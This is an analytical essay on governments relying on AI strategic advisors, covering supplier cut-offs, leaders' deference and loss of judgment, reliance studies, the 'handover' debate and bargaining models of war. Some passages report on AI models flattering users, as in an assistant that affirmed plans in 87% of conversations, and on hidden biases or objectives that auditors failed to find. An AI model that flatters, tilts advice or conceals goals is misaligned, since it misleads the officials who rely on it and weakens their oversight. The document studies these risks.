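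Dada proposes that middle powers bargain together. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, and Norway and Canada have energy. She also suggests offering American companies sites for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The European Union started work on its own capacity before the Fable order. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres.

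A group of allies could share one advisor. They would split the cost, but they would first have to agree on its values, and they would need separate copies so that members could keep secrets from one another. Greece and Turkey are both in NATO, and neither would want the other to read its questions about the Aegean. A hidden bias in a shared model would also affect every member at once.

| Response | What it secures | What it costs or leaves open |
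|---|---|---|
| National model | Access, privacy, control of values | Most expensive, probably weaker, and the domestic maker could tilt it |
| Open-weight model at home | Access and privacy | Weaker, keeps its maker's leanings, and rivals can rehearse on it |
| Several suppliers | Cover for one failure, and a check on tilted advice | More companies to trust, and little help if all are from one country |
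| Contracts and escrow | Price, notice, and cover for a bankrupt supplier | The supplier's government can override them |
| Shared allied system | Shared cost and more bargaining power | Slow agreement, and one fault affects every member |

How much accuracy a government should give up for secure access depends partly on how well its own staff can take over when an advisor is unavailable. In the earlier example, where the threat is real with probability 0.3, the average loss is 9.8 with a foreign advisor that is right 90% of the time and 10.9 with a domestic one that is right 87% of the time. If the foreign advisor is unavailable for a share *s* of decisions and human staff who are right 80% of the time take over, the average loss is 9.8 + 3.8*s*. The foreign advisor is the better choice unless it is unavailable for more than about 30% of decisions. If the government has let its staff go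 and can only act against every possible threat, for a loss of 20 each time, that limit falls to about 11%.

Both limits assume that cut-offs come at random, but a cut-off is more likely and more harmful during a dispute with the supplier's home state, which is also when biased advice would do the most damage. To prepare for this, a government that normally uses a better foreign model could keep a weaker one at home and consult it regularly, so that its staff already know how far to trust it when the foreign model becomes unavailable or suspect.

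## Deference to the advisor and the loss of political judgment

A leader who has good grounds to trust her advisor will often do best by acting on its recommendation in place of her own judgment. Say she faces decisions with two options, one right and one wrong. The advisor picks the right one 95% of the time, she picks it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the advisor's share of the disagreements is

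$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.320} \approx 89\%$$

Suppose a leader facing yes-or-no decisions would be right 70% of the time on her own, her AI advisor is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she always defers, she is right 95% of the time. If she overrules the advisor in a random half of their disagreements, that falls to 82.5%. To do better by overruling it, she needs a sign that is more than eight times as likely to appear when the advisor is wrong as when she is. A strong feeling that the advisor is wrong will rarely be enough, because she probably has that feeling in most of their disagreements.

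### What the calculation leaves out

A leader and her advisor may make the same mistakes for the same reason, for example because both rely on the same staged photographs. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time and the leader 70%, and she is also wrong in four out of five cases where the advisor is wrong. The advisor is then right in 96% of their disagreements, compared with 89% if their errors were independent. This makes deference look better, although the advisor has not improved. But her agreement is no longer evidence that the advisor is right. Of the recommendations she agrees with, 5.5% are wrong, compared with 2.2% if their errors were independent. That is slightly worse than the advisor's overall error rate of 5%.

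An average also hides the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose one decision in 200 has no precedent, and the advisor gets such decisions right only half the time, while the leader still manages 70%. A mistake costs 1 in an ordinary case and 500 in the unprecedented one. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the leader does | Ordinary mistakes in 200 decisions | Chance of a mistake in the unprecedented case | Expected loss |
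|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 9.5 | 50% | 259.5 |
| Always decides for herself | 59.7 | 30% | 209.7 |
| Defers except in the unprecedented case | 9.5 | 30% | 159.5 |

The leader who always decides for herself makes about six times as many mistakes and still loses less. This assumes she is still right 70% of the time in a situation nobody has faced before, which is optimistic. If she would also be guessing, she gains nothing by deciding the unprecedented case herself. She also has to recognise the case when it arrives.

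In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov was justified in overruling a good system because he knew something about nuclear strategy that its designers had not built in.

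The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. In the fishing dispute, the answer depended on how bad a war would be, so an advisor that is right 95% of the time by the president's priorities might be right 60% of the time by the opposition's. People who share a goal have a good reason to defer to whoever is best at reaching it, but if they disagree about the goal, deferring to the advisor means letting its priorities settle the disagreement.

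### How a leader loses real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A president with no view of her own on a border crisis will sign what her advisor proposes, so she has formal authority and the advisor has real authority.

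In their model, the person in charge chooses how much effort to spend on finding out for herself. Let *E* be the chance that she learns which option is best, at a cost of *E*²/2. If she learns it, she chooses that option and gains 1. If she doesn't, the advisor has a usable answer with probability *e*, and she approves it and gains *α* on average. *α* is below 1 because the advisor's goals differ somewhat from hers. Her expected gain and her best choice of effort are

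$$U = E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}E^2 \qquad\qquad E^* = 1 - e\,\alpha$$

The better the advice and the closer the advisor's goals are to the leader's, the less she should find out for herself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human staff has a 0.6 chance of learning enough to recommend an option (*e*) and a 0.8 chance of preferring the same option as she does (*α*). She should then set her own chance of finding the best option (*E*) at 0.52, and she approves a recommendation without knowing the best option in 29% of cases. With an AI advisor at 0.9 on both, she should set *E* at 0.19, and she approves without knowing in 73% of cases. Deferring more is not a mistake on her part, because her expected gain rises from 0.62 to 0.83.

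If a new version of the advisor pursues somewhat different goals and *α* drops to 0.3, she should raise her own effort to 0.73, which would give her 0.54. If she no longer has the people or the habits for that and stays at 0.19, she gets 0.39, much less than she had before she bought the advisor.

Leaders probably lose their political judgment in small steps that each look sensible. For example, a president rarely overrules the advisor and usually regrets it when she does, so she stops reading the background papers. The finance ministry then questions why it pays 300 analysts to write them. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate makes less effort when his superior is likely to override him, so the analysts who remain put less work into their papers once the advisor's view always wins. After a few years, the president's own judgment is worse, which gives her even less reason to overrule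 the advisor.

| Leader's own accuracy | Advisor right when they disagree | Most that her judgment can add to the advisor's 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 3.5 points |
| 60% | 93% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5 points |

The case for deference gets stronger with each row, but the country is also worse off if the advisor fails or the supplier withdraws it.

A crisis speeds this up. If a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, the leader's judgment prevents an average of at most 3.5 units per decision, even when she is at her best and always knows when to use it. While a rival's troops are moving, spending a night checking the advice can easily do more harm than that.

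Political incentives also favor deference. Suppose a leader loses 2 points of public standing if she follows bad advice, because she can share the blame, and 10 if she rejects good advice. To protect her standing, she should overrule the advisor only if she is more than 83% sure that it is wrong. If she were 75% sure, she would sign an order she thinks is a mistake. The political cover that Shulman hoped public advice would give officials can therefore also lead them to follow advice they think is wrong.

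Tretter (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how AI can create an illusion of certainty. Politicians may come to presume that its proposal has no alternative, which can quickly lead to technocracy. A minister can easily turn an estimate of 12% into "the system says it is safe" at a press conference, and may believe it.

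### Evidence on reliance and skill

Nobody has measured this decline in a cabinet. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary people, students, doctors and programmers.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public and the algorithm was not a chatbot, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, though a head of government who has used a chatbot for six months may well be in the group most prone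 to the bias.

Several later studies looked at how using AI affects people's skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When the centres' highly experienced doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

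In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Those who used the assistant to understand the code did better than those who had it write the code. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students in 2025. Students with a plain chatbot did better in practice sessions but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

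For a government, the results on learners may matter more than the result on experienced doctors. A president in her sixties has already developed her judgment, but a junior analyst who never writes a first draft may not develop the judgment needed to tell a president, twenty years later, that the advisor is wrong. None of these studies tested political judgment, though, and the ability to read a rival's intentions may fade faster or more slowly than the ability to spot a growth on a screen.

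### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

A leader could still be safe if she noticed when an advisor became unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered those again. The researchers instructed the assistant to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong answer with others.

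When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant more than the wrong one, taking the accurate assistant's advice 67% of the time and the wrong one's 21%. Without that feedback, they took the accurate assistant's advice 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

Feedback did not always stop people from deferring to the assistant either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. Students who had just seen the assistant give four wrong answers in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time. They knew it was often wrong, but rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations. In the fourth experiment, participants took advice from an AI more often than from a human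 (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the human.

The participants knew little about the subject, since the students in the first experiment got only 49% of the two-option questions right at the start. The conversations lasted about a minute on average, and nobody had staff to help them. A president has more knowledge, more help and more reason to be careful, but she gets worse feedback, and feedback was the factor that mattered most. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on political matters may be late, hard to separate from the effects of other causes, or absent altogether because the matter is never decisively resolved. Most of a strategic advisor's recommendations concern matters like these.

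People can also lose their judgment without being persuaded. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The 572 participants included the human advisors.

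| Discussed the decision with | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but they still did roughly what they had meant to do.

Part of the explanation is that the AI rarely disagreed with participants. It affirmed what they wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never challenged it outright. Participants who found their advisor more agreeable also found it less manipulative. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to donate, its answer was the full £97 in all 20 attempts, but in conversations with participants it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors.

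This finding bears on leaders differently from the first study. The decision was small but, much like a choice between goals, had no correct answer. A president who asked such an advisor about a war she already favoured might think she had consulted an excellent independent mind, though she would not be deferring to it at all. If she had replaced her staff with it, she would also have lost the people who used to disagree with her. A ministry that tested the advisor with single questions would miss this problem, because the model's answers changed in conversation.

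### The case for handing over

Some people think wholesale deference to AI could be good. Scott Alexander made the case in *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He distinguishes what he calls "handoverism" from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans at the expense of their interests. Handoverism still puts human interests first, and holds that they might be best served by giving control to aligned AI systems, meaning systems that really do pursue those interests. Alexander regards the state as a service provider. He argues that people would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or presidents.

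The weakest version of Alexander's argument concerns armies. Would-be tyrants need workers and soldiers, who might refuse to cooperate. Once AI replaces both, a president with obedient machines could seize power whenever he liked, and requiring several officials to approve each order would only let those officials seize it together. Alexander therefore wants AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself. He argues that this differs little from today's reliance on human soldiers who believe in democracy, except that it is more final.

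In a stronger version, an AI runs for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a future Claude that is wiser than every human candidate, cannot lie, wants only to serve, and has policies closer to the reader's own views than any rival's. He thinks current politicians do enormous harm by comparison. In another version, each citizen has an AI representative that votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. She can override it at any time.

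*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and fight. If AI takes over these roles, governments lose a strong reason to care what citizens want, even without a coup or an AI rebellion. Companies that no longer need workers could weaken citizens' influence further by using their wealth to shape laws.

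The two sides mostly disagree about how far an AI's loyalty can replace people's leverage over it. Alexander's hypothetical candidate is perfectly aligned, which would leave little to fear from her. Kulveit and colleagues' concern applies when nobody can be sure of an AI's alignment, and when people could no longer correct a mistake after discovering it. The audit evidence discussed earlier favours the second view for now, since auditors with the same access as ordinary customers failed to find a hidden objective even in a modest model. The right to override a representative is also only formal authority, because a citizen who has not followed the thousands of hours of negotiation has no more real control than a president who signs what she is given.

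In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that good results are not enough to make public decisions legitimate, so his objection would hold even if an AI governed well. The people affected must also be able to take part in the process and understand it, and reliance on algorithms that nobody can follow reduces both. Alexander suspects that resistance to AI rule comes from a nationalist wish to see one's own kind on top, but Danaher's argument does not depend on that wish, since it would apply equally to a human oracle whose reasons nobody could follow.

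Danaher's standard is demanding, because few citizens understand even how a central bank sets interest rates. But a legislature can question the bank's governor and can usually change the law he works under. Similar oversight could make deference to an advisor acceptable on narrow questions with agreed goals, such as where to position medical supplies. Deference is much harder to accept for a war, where citizens can reasonably ask an elected person why their children are fighting and expect her to have her own answer.

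Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. She writes that an employee of a large AI company told her he did not prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (thezvi, December 2026) that every alternative people suggest is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. He reports that Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, but also thinks that on the current path they would soon lose it.

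These arguments are about systems far more capable than today's. Governments already face a smaller version of the choice of whether to defer to AI, and they can choose differently for each kind of decision.

### Ways to keep judgment in use

The easiest safeguard is for the leader to write down her decision, her reasons and her confidence before she sees the advice. This keeps her view independent of the advisor's. After a hundred decisions or so, she can also see how often she was right when they disagreed. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they saw an AI's suggestion, or wait for it, reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but people liked these designs less.

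A leader who writes down her own answer before consulting the advisor may still abandon it too easily. In Jones and colleagues' study, all participants recorded their answers and their confidence first, and many still switched to a wrong answer. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, however, people's first figure strongly predicted their final one. Confidence may explain the difference, since Jones and colleagues found that more confident participants were less likely to change their answers. A useful rule would require a leader who changes her answer to say which new fact persuaded her.

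Governments can also practise without the advisor. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, largely because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A cabinet could switch off its advisor for one reversible decision in 20, chosen at random. With the accuracy figures above, this would cause 1.25 extra mistakes per 100 decisions, all of which the government could undo. It would also reveal any decline in the cabinet's own judgment early. Exercises based on invented crises carry less risk but may not feel real enough to maintain anyone's judgment.

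Preserving a staff is more expensive, and paying the salaries is not enough. If Aghion and Tirole are right about subordinates, analysts will work carefully only if their work sometimes determines a decision. A government could leave whole subjects to them, or require the president to read their dissent before the advisor's reply to it. After the surprise of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Such a unit can become a formality that everyone ignores, but it at least gives someone a reason to keep looking for facts that would change the decision.

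Disclosure would let outsiders see how much a leader relies on an advisor. The first prominent test is a letter from House Democrats challenging Donald Trump over his use of Grok (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They complain that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress before the Venezuelan operation. They also cite two cases of apparent overreliance on AI in the US military. In one, forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report about nuclear components, then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. In the other, a strike killed at least 123 children at an Iranian school, which the Democrats, citing press reports, attribute partly to overreliance on AI. Neither case shows that Grok was involved, as The Korea Times notes.

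According to MeriTalk, the lawmakers asked whether the White House logs and audits its staff's use of chatbots, what stops staff from entering classified information, and whether suppliers may train models on what staff enter. They wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all records the law requires.

The law's requirements are in dispute. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and in May a federal judge ordered White House staff to comply with it anyway. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* reports that the order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance. The order therefore does not apply to the prompts a president types himself, which matter most here. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*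 reports that judges on appeal pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents ends.

The rules for ordinary agencies are clearer. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes National Archives guidance that agencies should record AI use and its results when they rely on them in decisions. Congress may also press harder in 2027, when Robert Garcia, one of the letter's two signatories, will probably chair the House Oversight Committee. But WHDH's *White House warns Dems planned Trump investigations could cross into criminal conduct* reports a White House warning that Democrats' planned investigations could amount to crimes.

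Disclosure can also make deference worse. If every recommendation eventually becomes public, a leader who overrules the advisor and turns out to be wrong will have the rejected advice held against her, and the 83% threshold in the earlier example becomes realistic. A legislature could reduce this effect by requiring the leader to record her own first judgment and reasons in the same file as the recommendation, and having a committee read both before the outcome is known. She could then defend a reasonable decision that went badly, provided she had recorded a reason for it at the time.

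## States with advisors and states without them

A government with a superhuman advisor would have an advantage over governments without one. Much of that advantage would probably come in negotiations, because states settle most disputes without fighting, and what each side can demand depends on how both think a war would go.

### What a better-advised state can take

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that roughly matches the war's likely result and saves them the cost of fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. A expects *p* − *c*ₐ from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share *x* with

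$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

If each state has an even chance of winning and war costs each 0.1, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. The range is 0.2 wide, the total cost of the war to both.

The formula does not determine where in the range they end up. If neither side knows how much the other would concede, they may agree on half each. If A knows that B would concede up to 0.6, and B does not know that A would accept 0.4, A can hold out for 0.6. In the version where A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight, Fearon shows that a fully informed A takes the whole 0.2. B accepts because war would leave it no better off.

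Reading the rival's intentions is only one way for an advisor to improve A's share.

| What A's advisor does | Most that B would concede | Gain over an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Works out B's true limit | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Picks a month when war would cost B 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Finds a war plan that raises A's odds of victory to 60% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Notices that B thinks it has only a 30% chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.3 |

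In the last row, B settles for 0.2 although fighting would have been worth 0.4 to it. A rival's advisor that reads B correctly can get B to accept less than war would bring if B misjudges its own strength, but not if B is well informed. So a badly advised state may lose more through its own mistakes than through its rival's skill, and a merely competent advisor would be enough to prevent that.

An advisor that explores many options at once can also find deals that help both sides. Fearon points out that states can make almost any dispute divisible by adding money or linking it to another issue, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Suppose one draft treaty in 50 contains a package that both governments prefer to their current positions. A staff that writes ten drafts has an 18% chance of finding one, and software that writes 230 has a 99% chance. Somebody still has to recognise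 the good draft, which requires an accurate understanding of what the rival wants.

### A rival whose limit is uncertain

Governments rarely know each other's limits. Suppose a war would do either 0.2 or 0.05 worth of damage to B, so that B would concede up to 0.7 or 0.55 to avoid it, and A cannot tell which. B would accept a demand of 0.55 in either case. A demand of 0.7 starts a war if B would concede only 0.55, and war is worth 0.4 to A.

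If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is the softer kind, the bold demand brings 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 on average, more than the 0.55 from the safe option. A rational government therefore makes the bold demand and accepts a 30% risk of war. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the bold demand brings only 0.52 on average, so it chooses the safe option.

| A's estimate that B is the softer kind | Without an advisor | With an advisor that reads B perfectly |
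|---|---|---|
| 70% | A demands 0.7, and war follows in 30% of cases | No war, and B does no worse than before |
| 40% | A demands 0.55, and there is no war | No war, but a softer B now concedes 0.7 |

An advisor on one side can thus prevent a war that ignorance would have caused. But if A's rival is weaker than it looks, the rival can lose what A used to leave it out of caution. A government may welcome its neighbour's advisor because of the first effect or fear it because of the second.

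Both cases assume that the advisor's estimate is exact. Suppose A's advisor puts B's limit at 0.6, but the true limit could be anywhere between 0.58 and 0.62. If A's leader demands 0.6, she gets a war half the time and averages 0.5, no more than she would get from an even split. If she demands 0.58, she gets it every time. The advisor was off by at most 0.02, and the loss came from treating its estimate as exact. Forethought recommends tracking and publishing where such tools do well and badly, so that people do not trust them too much. That is harder for a state whose advisor works on secret negotiations.

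### How long a lead would last

The history of AI so far suggests that a lead in the underlying models doesn't last long. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released only months earlier.

The gap was visible again in September 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. The best open-weight models were Chinese, and Xiaomi put its own at 46.3 and its nearest rivals at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. This gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months, since the top score had been 53 only three weeks earlier. The index also does not test strategic advice,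 and Chinese laboratories may have better models than they publish.

How much a six-month lead matters depends partly on how long the dispute lasts. It would cover all of a three-week border crisis but only a tenth of a five-year trade negotiation. In a slow negotiation, the side without an advisor should stall until it has one, and the side with an advisor has a reason to set deadlines. Some gains also outlast the lead. If A takes land from B while A is better advised, B won't automatically get it back when it has its own advisor.

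A state that catches up by downloading a model may still lack satellites, embassies and intercepted calls. Running many copies is less of an obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations cost $1 to $2 each, so even a poor ministry could pay for a thousand. But if results keep improving with much larger budgets, the United States would benefit most, since it has most of the world's computing power for AI.

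The lead would also matter less if the limits on prediction leave the best possible advisor only slightly better than a good one.

### Fear of a rival's advisor

A state that expects to become weaker has a motive to act before that happens. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how strong the motive can be. Suppose states A and B would each have a 50% chance of winning a war this year, and B expects A's new advisor to raise A's chance to 60% from next year onwards. B values its share of what is in dispute each year at 90% of the previous year's, so this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together for nine tenths.

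If B fights now, it can expect 0.4. If it waits, A will use its new strength to push B down to 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 from next year. The most that A can offer to keep the peace is everything in dispute for one year, which gives B

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$$

This is less than 0.4, so B attacks. With these numbers, B attacks whenever it expects A's odds to rise above about 57%. Both sides know this and would prefer a deal, but A cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, not an attack.

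The result depends on what the advisor does. If it only identifies B's limit and does not change the odds of victory, B can expect 0.4 from next year, the same as from fighting now, and any concession this year makes waiting better than fighting. So in this model, an advisor that improves A's war plans gives B a reason to attack, but one that only helps A negotiate does not. B probably cannot tell which kind A has.

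A war between nuclear powers could do far more damage than most disputes are worth, so the motive for attack mostly disappears. A state loses much less by attempting sabotage. If B would lose 0.05 from A's advisor and 0.02 from a sabotage attempt that works half the time, the attempt prevents an average loss of 0.025 and is worth making, provided A does not retaliate. Sabotage can therefore be tempting when the expected shift in power is too small to justify a war.

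*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known argument about AI more capable than an advisor. It expects that no major power will let a rival gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. It predicts that states will threaten to disable such a project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres, and that this threat may deter everyone from racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist and that states would have to maintain carefully, and says it is not calling for attacks. Better strategy is part of what rivals would fear. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford lists honing battlefield strategy among the things the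 argument expects superintelligence to provide.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence requires red lines that others can monitor and that everyone understands. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the other side must weigh gains and losses as expected. Governments may also be too slow to develop the methods of sabotage in time.

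Critics have mostly attacked the requirement for monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are visible but may be a poor guide to progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 apparently surprised senior American officials of two administrations. Breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, and development takes place in many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets in order to win. A government with poor information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and each side may conclude that it has to strike first because the other is about to.

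The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and denies that MAIM settles into a stable balance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this inclination into deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making a country's AI industry harder to cripple. That would lower the value of sabotage in the example above. If an attack worked only one time in ten, it would save B only 0.005.

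An advisor looks harder to monitor than superintelligence. A government can run one on the same computers that serve ordinary chatbots, and satellite photographs would not reveal the difference. A state may also exaggerate its advisor's abilities to win concessions, or hide the advisor to avoid sabotage. If dangerous projects are rare, most alarms will be false, as with warnings of war. Once an advisor exists, its owner can copy it to another building, so sabotage would have to come early, when the evidence is weakest.

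### What happened in the "Intelligence Rising" games

Role-playing games give a rough idea of how people behave under these pressures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, "Intelligence Rising", held between September 2020 and July 2024. Small teams played the American and Chinese governments and several AI companies, which competed to build AI as transformative as the steam engine or farming.

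In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams stole one another's research in nearly all of them. Players also seemed to find a build-up of cyber capabilities more destabilising than a build-up of armed forces. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be because cyber capabilities, unlike armies, can grow in secret. A strategic advisor could also be developed in secret.

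In the few games where states agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually broke the agreement, and deals negotiated in the final minutes often ended in conflict. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed to strict verification. No team that was ready to deploy the decisive system delayed it for safety reasons, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

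These past games are weak evidence. They covered a race for AI, not the use of advisors. Many players already worried about AI risk, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in the subject. The rules allowed attacks and made the contest roughly zero-sum. The conclusions come from three facilitators who also steered the stories and wrote the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. The games do show that fear of losing a race can lead players who know about the dangers to attack.

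### Advisors on both sides

If every major state had a good advisor, the world could be more peaceful. Goldstein and Salib argue that China's progress makes cooperation the rational choice for the United States, and a similar argument applies to advisors. Neither side could exploit the other's errors for long, and both would see how much they would lose by fighting. How much advisors would reduce the risk of war depends on what would otherwise cause it.

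The most promising case is a disagreement about strength. Suppose war would cost A and B each 0.1 of what is at stake. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each wants at least 0.6, and no split satisfies both. A deal becomes possible once their estimates add up to less than 120%. Fearon attributes such disagreements partly to secrets and partly to the difficulty of the problem, since analysts with the same facts can come to different conclusions about a complicated war. Advisors could greatly reduce the disagreement that comes from difficulty.

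Advisors could help two states avoid war even if their estimates were wrong, as long as the estimates agreed. If A's true chance of winning is 70% and both advisors estimate 50%, the two states will probably settle near the middle and avoid the war. A gets less than its strength would have brought, but it does not know that. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, but that would not make war more likely here.

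Secrets are harder for an advisor to deal with. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A brilliant advisor in Tokyo would presumably have recommended secrecy too. One in St Petersburg might have done some good, since the evidence was not entirely hidden, and Britain, Japan's ally, had a more accurate idea of the Japanese army than Russia did.

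States also hide how much they care about a dispute. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and any Russian government would have had a reason to issue the same warning, whether or not it meant to fight. The warning was cheap talk, which in Fearon's model does not change the other side's demand. Signals that a bluffing state would be less willing to send, such as mobilising troops, are more believable but can themselves cause the war. An advisor may be good at interpreting such signals and just as good at designing bluffs for its own side.

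Giving both states accurate advisors would not remove the motive for preventive war. In the example, B attacks although both sides agree about the odds now and next year. An honest advisor would tell B's president that her country is about to lose ground and that waiting would leave it worse off. Accurate advice also would not remove the motive for war when attacking first gives an advantage. If each side would win 60% of the time by attacking and 40% by defending, war costs of 0.1 each are only just enough to keep the peace. With any larger advantage for the attacker, there is no settlement that both sides have reason to keep. If AI planning helps attackers more than defenders, better advice narrows the range of settlements that both sides would keep.

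| Cause of war in Fearon's model | Effect of good advisors on both sides |
|---|---|
| Both sides overrate their chances because the problem is hard | Large reduction |
| One side has secret strengths or hides its limits | Some reduction, partly offset by better bluffs |
| One side expects to become weaker | None, unless the advisors help to enforce a deal |
| Striking first brings a large advantage | None, or worse if planning favours the attacker |

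The argument that AI advisors would help prevent wars is strong for wars that start from misjudgment but weak for wars that start from a lack of trust. It also depends on advisors recommending settlements, but the models in Payne's simulated crises never chose a concession, even when they were losing badly.

Fearon's analysis suggests a remedy for the third row. A rising state can have an interest in giving away part of its new strength, because this may spare it an attack. European powers once did something similar, compensating their neighbours when they gained territory. For A, this would mean sharing the advisor. If B's access keeps A's odds next year at 55% instead of 60%, B's best offer rises from 0.37 to about 0.415, and B no longer has a reason to attack. A gives up some of its advantage but avoids a war that would have lowered its payoff by 0.1.

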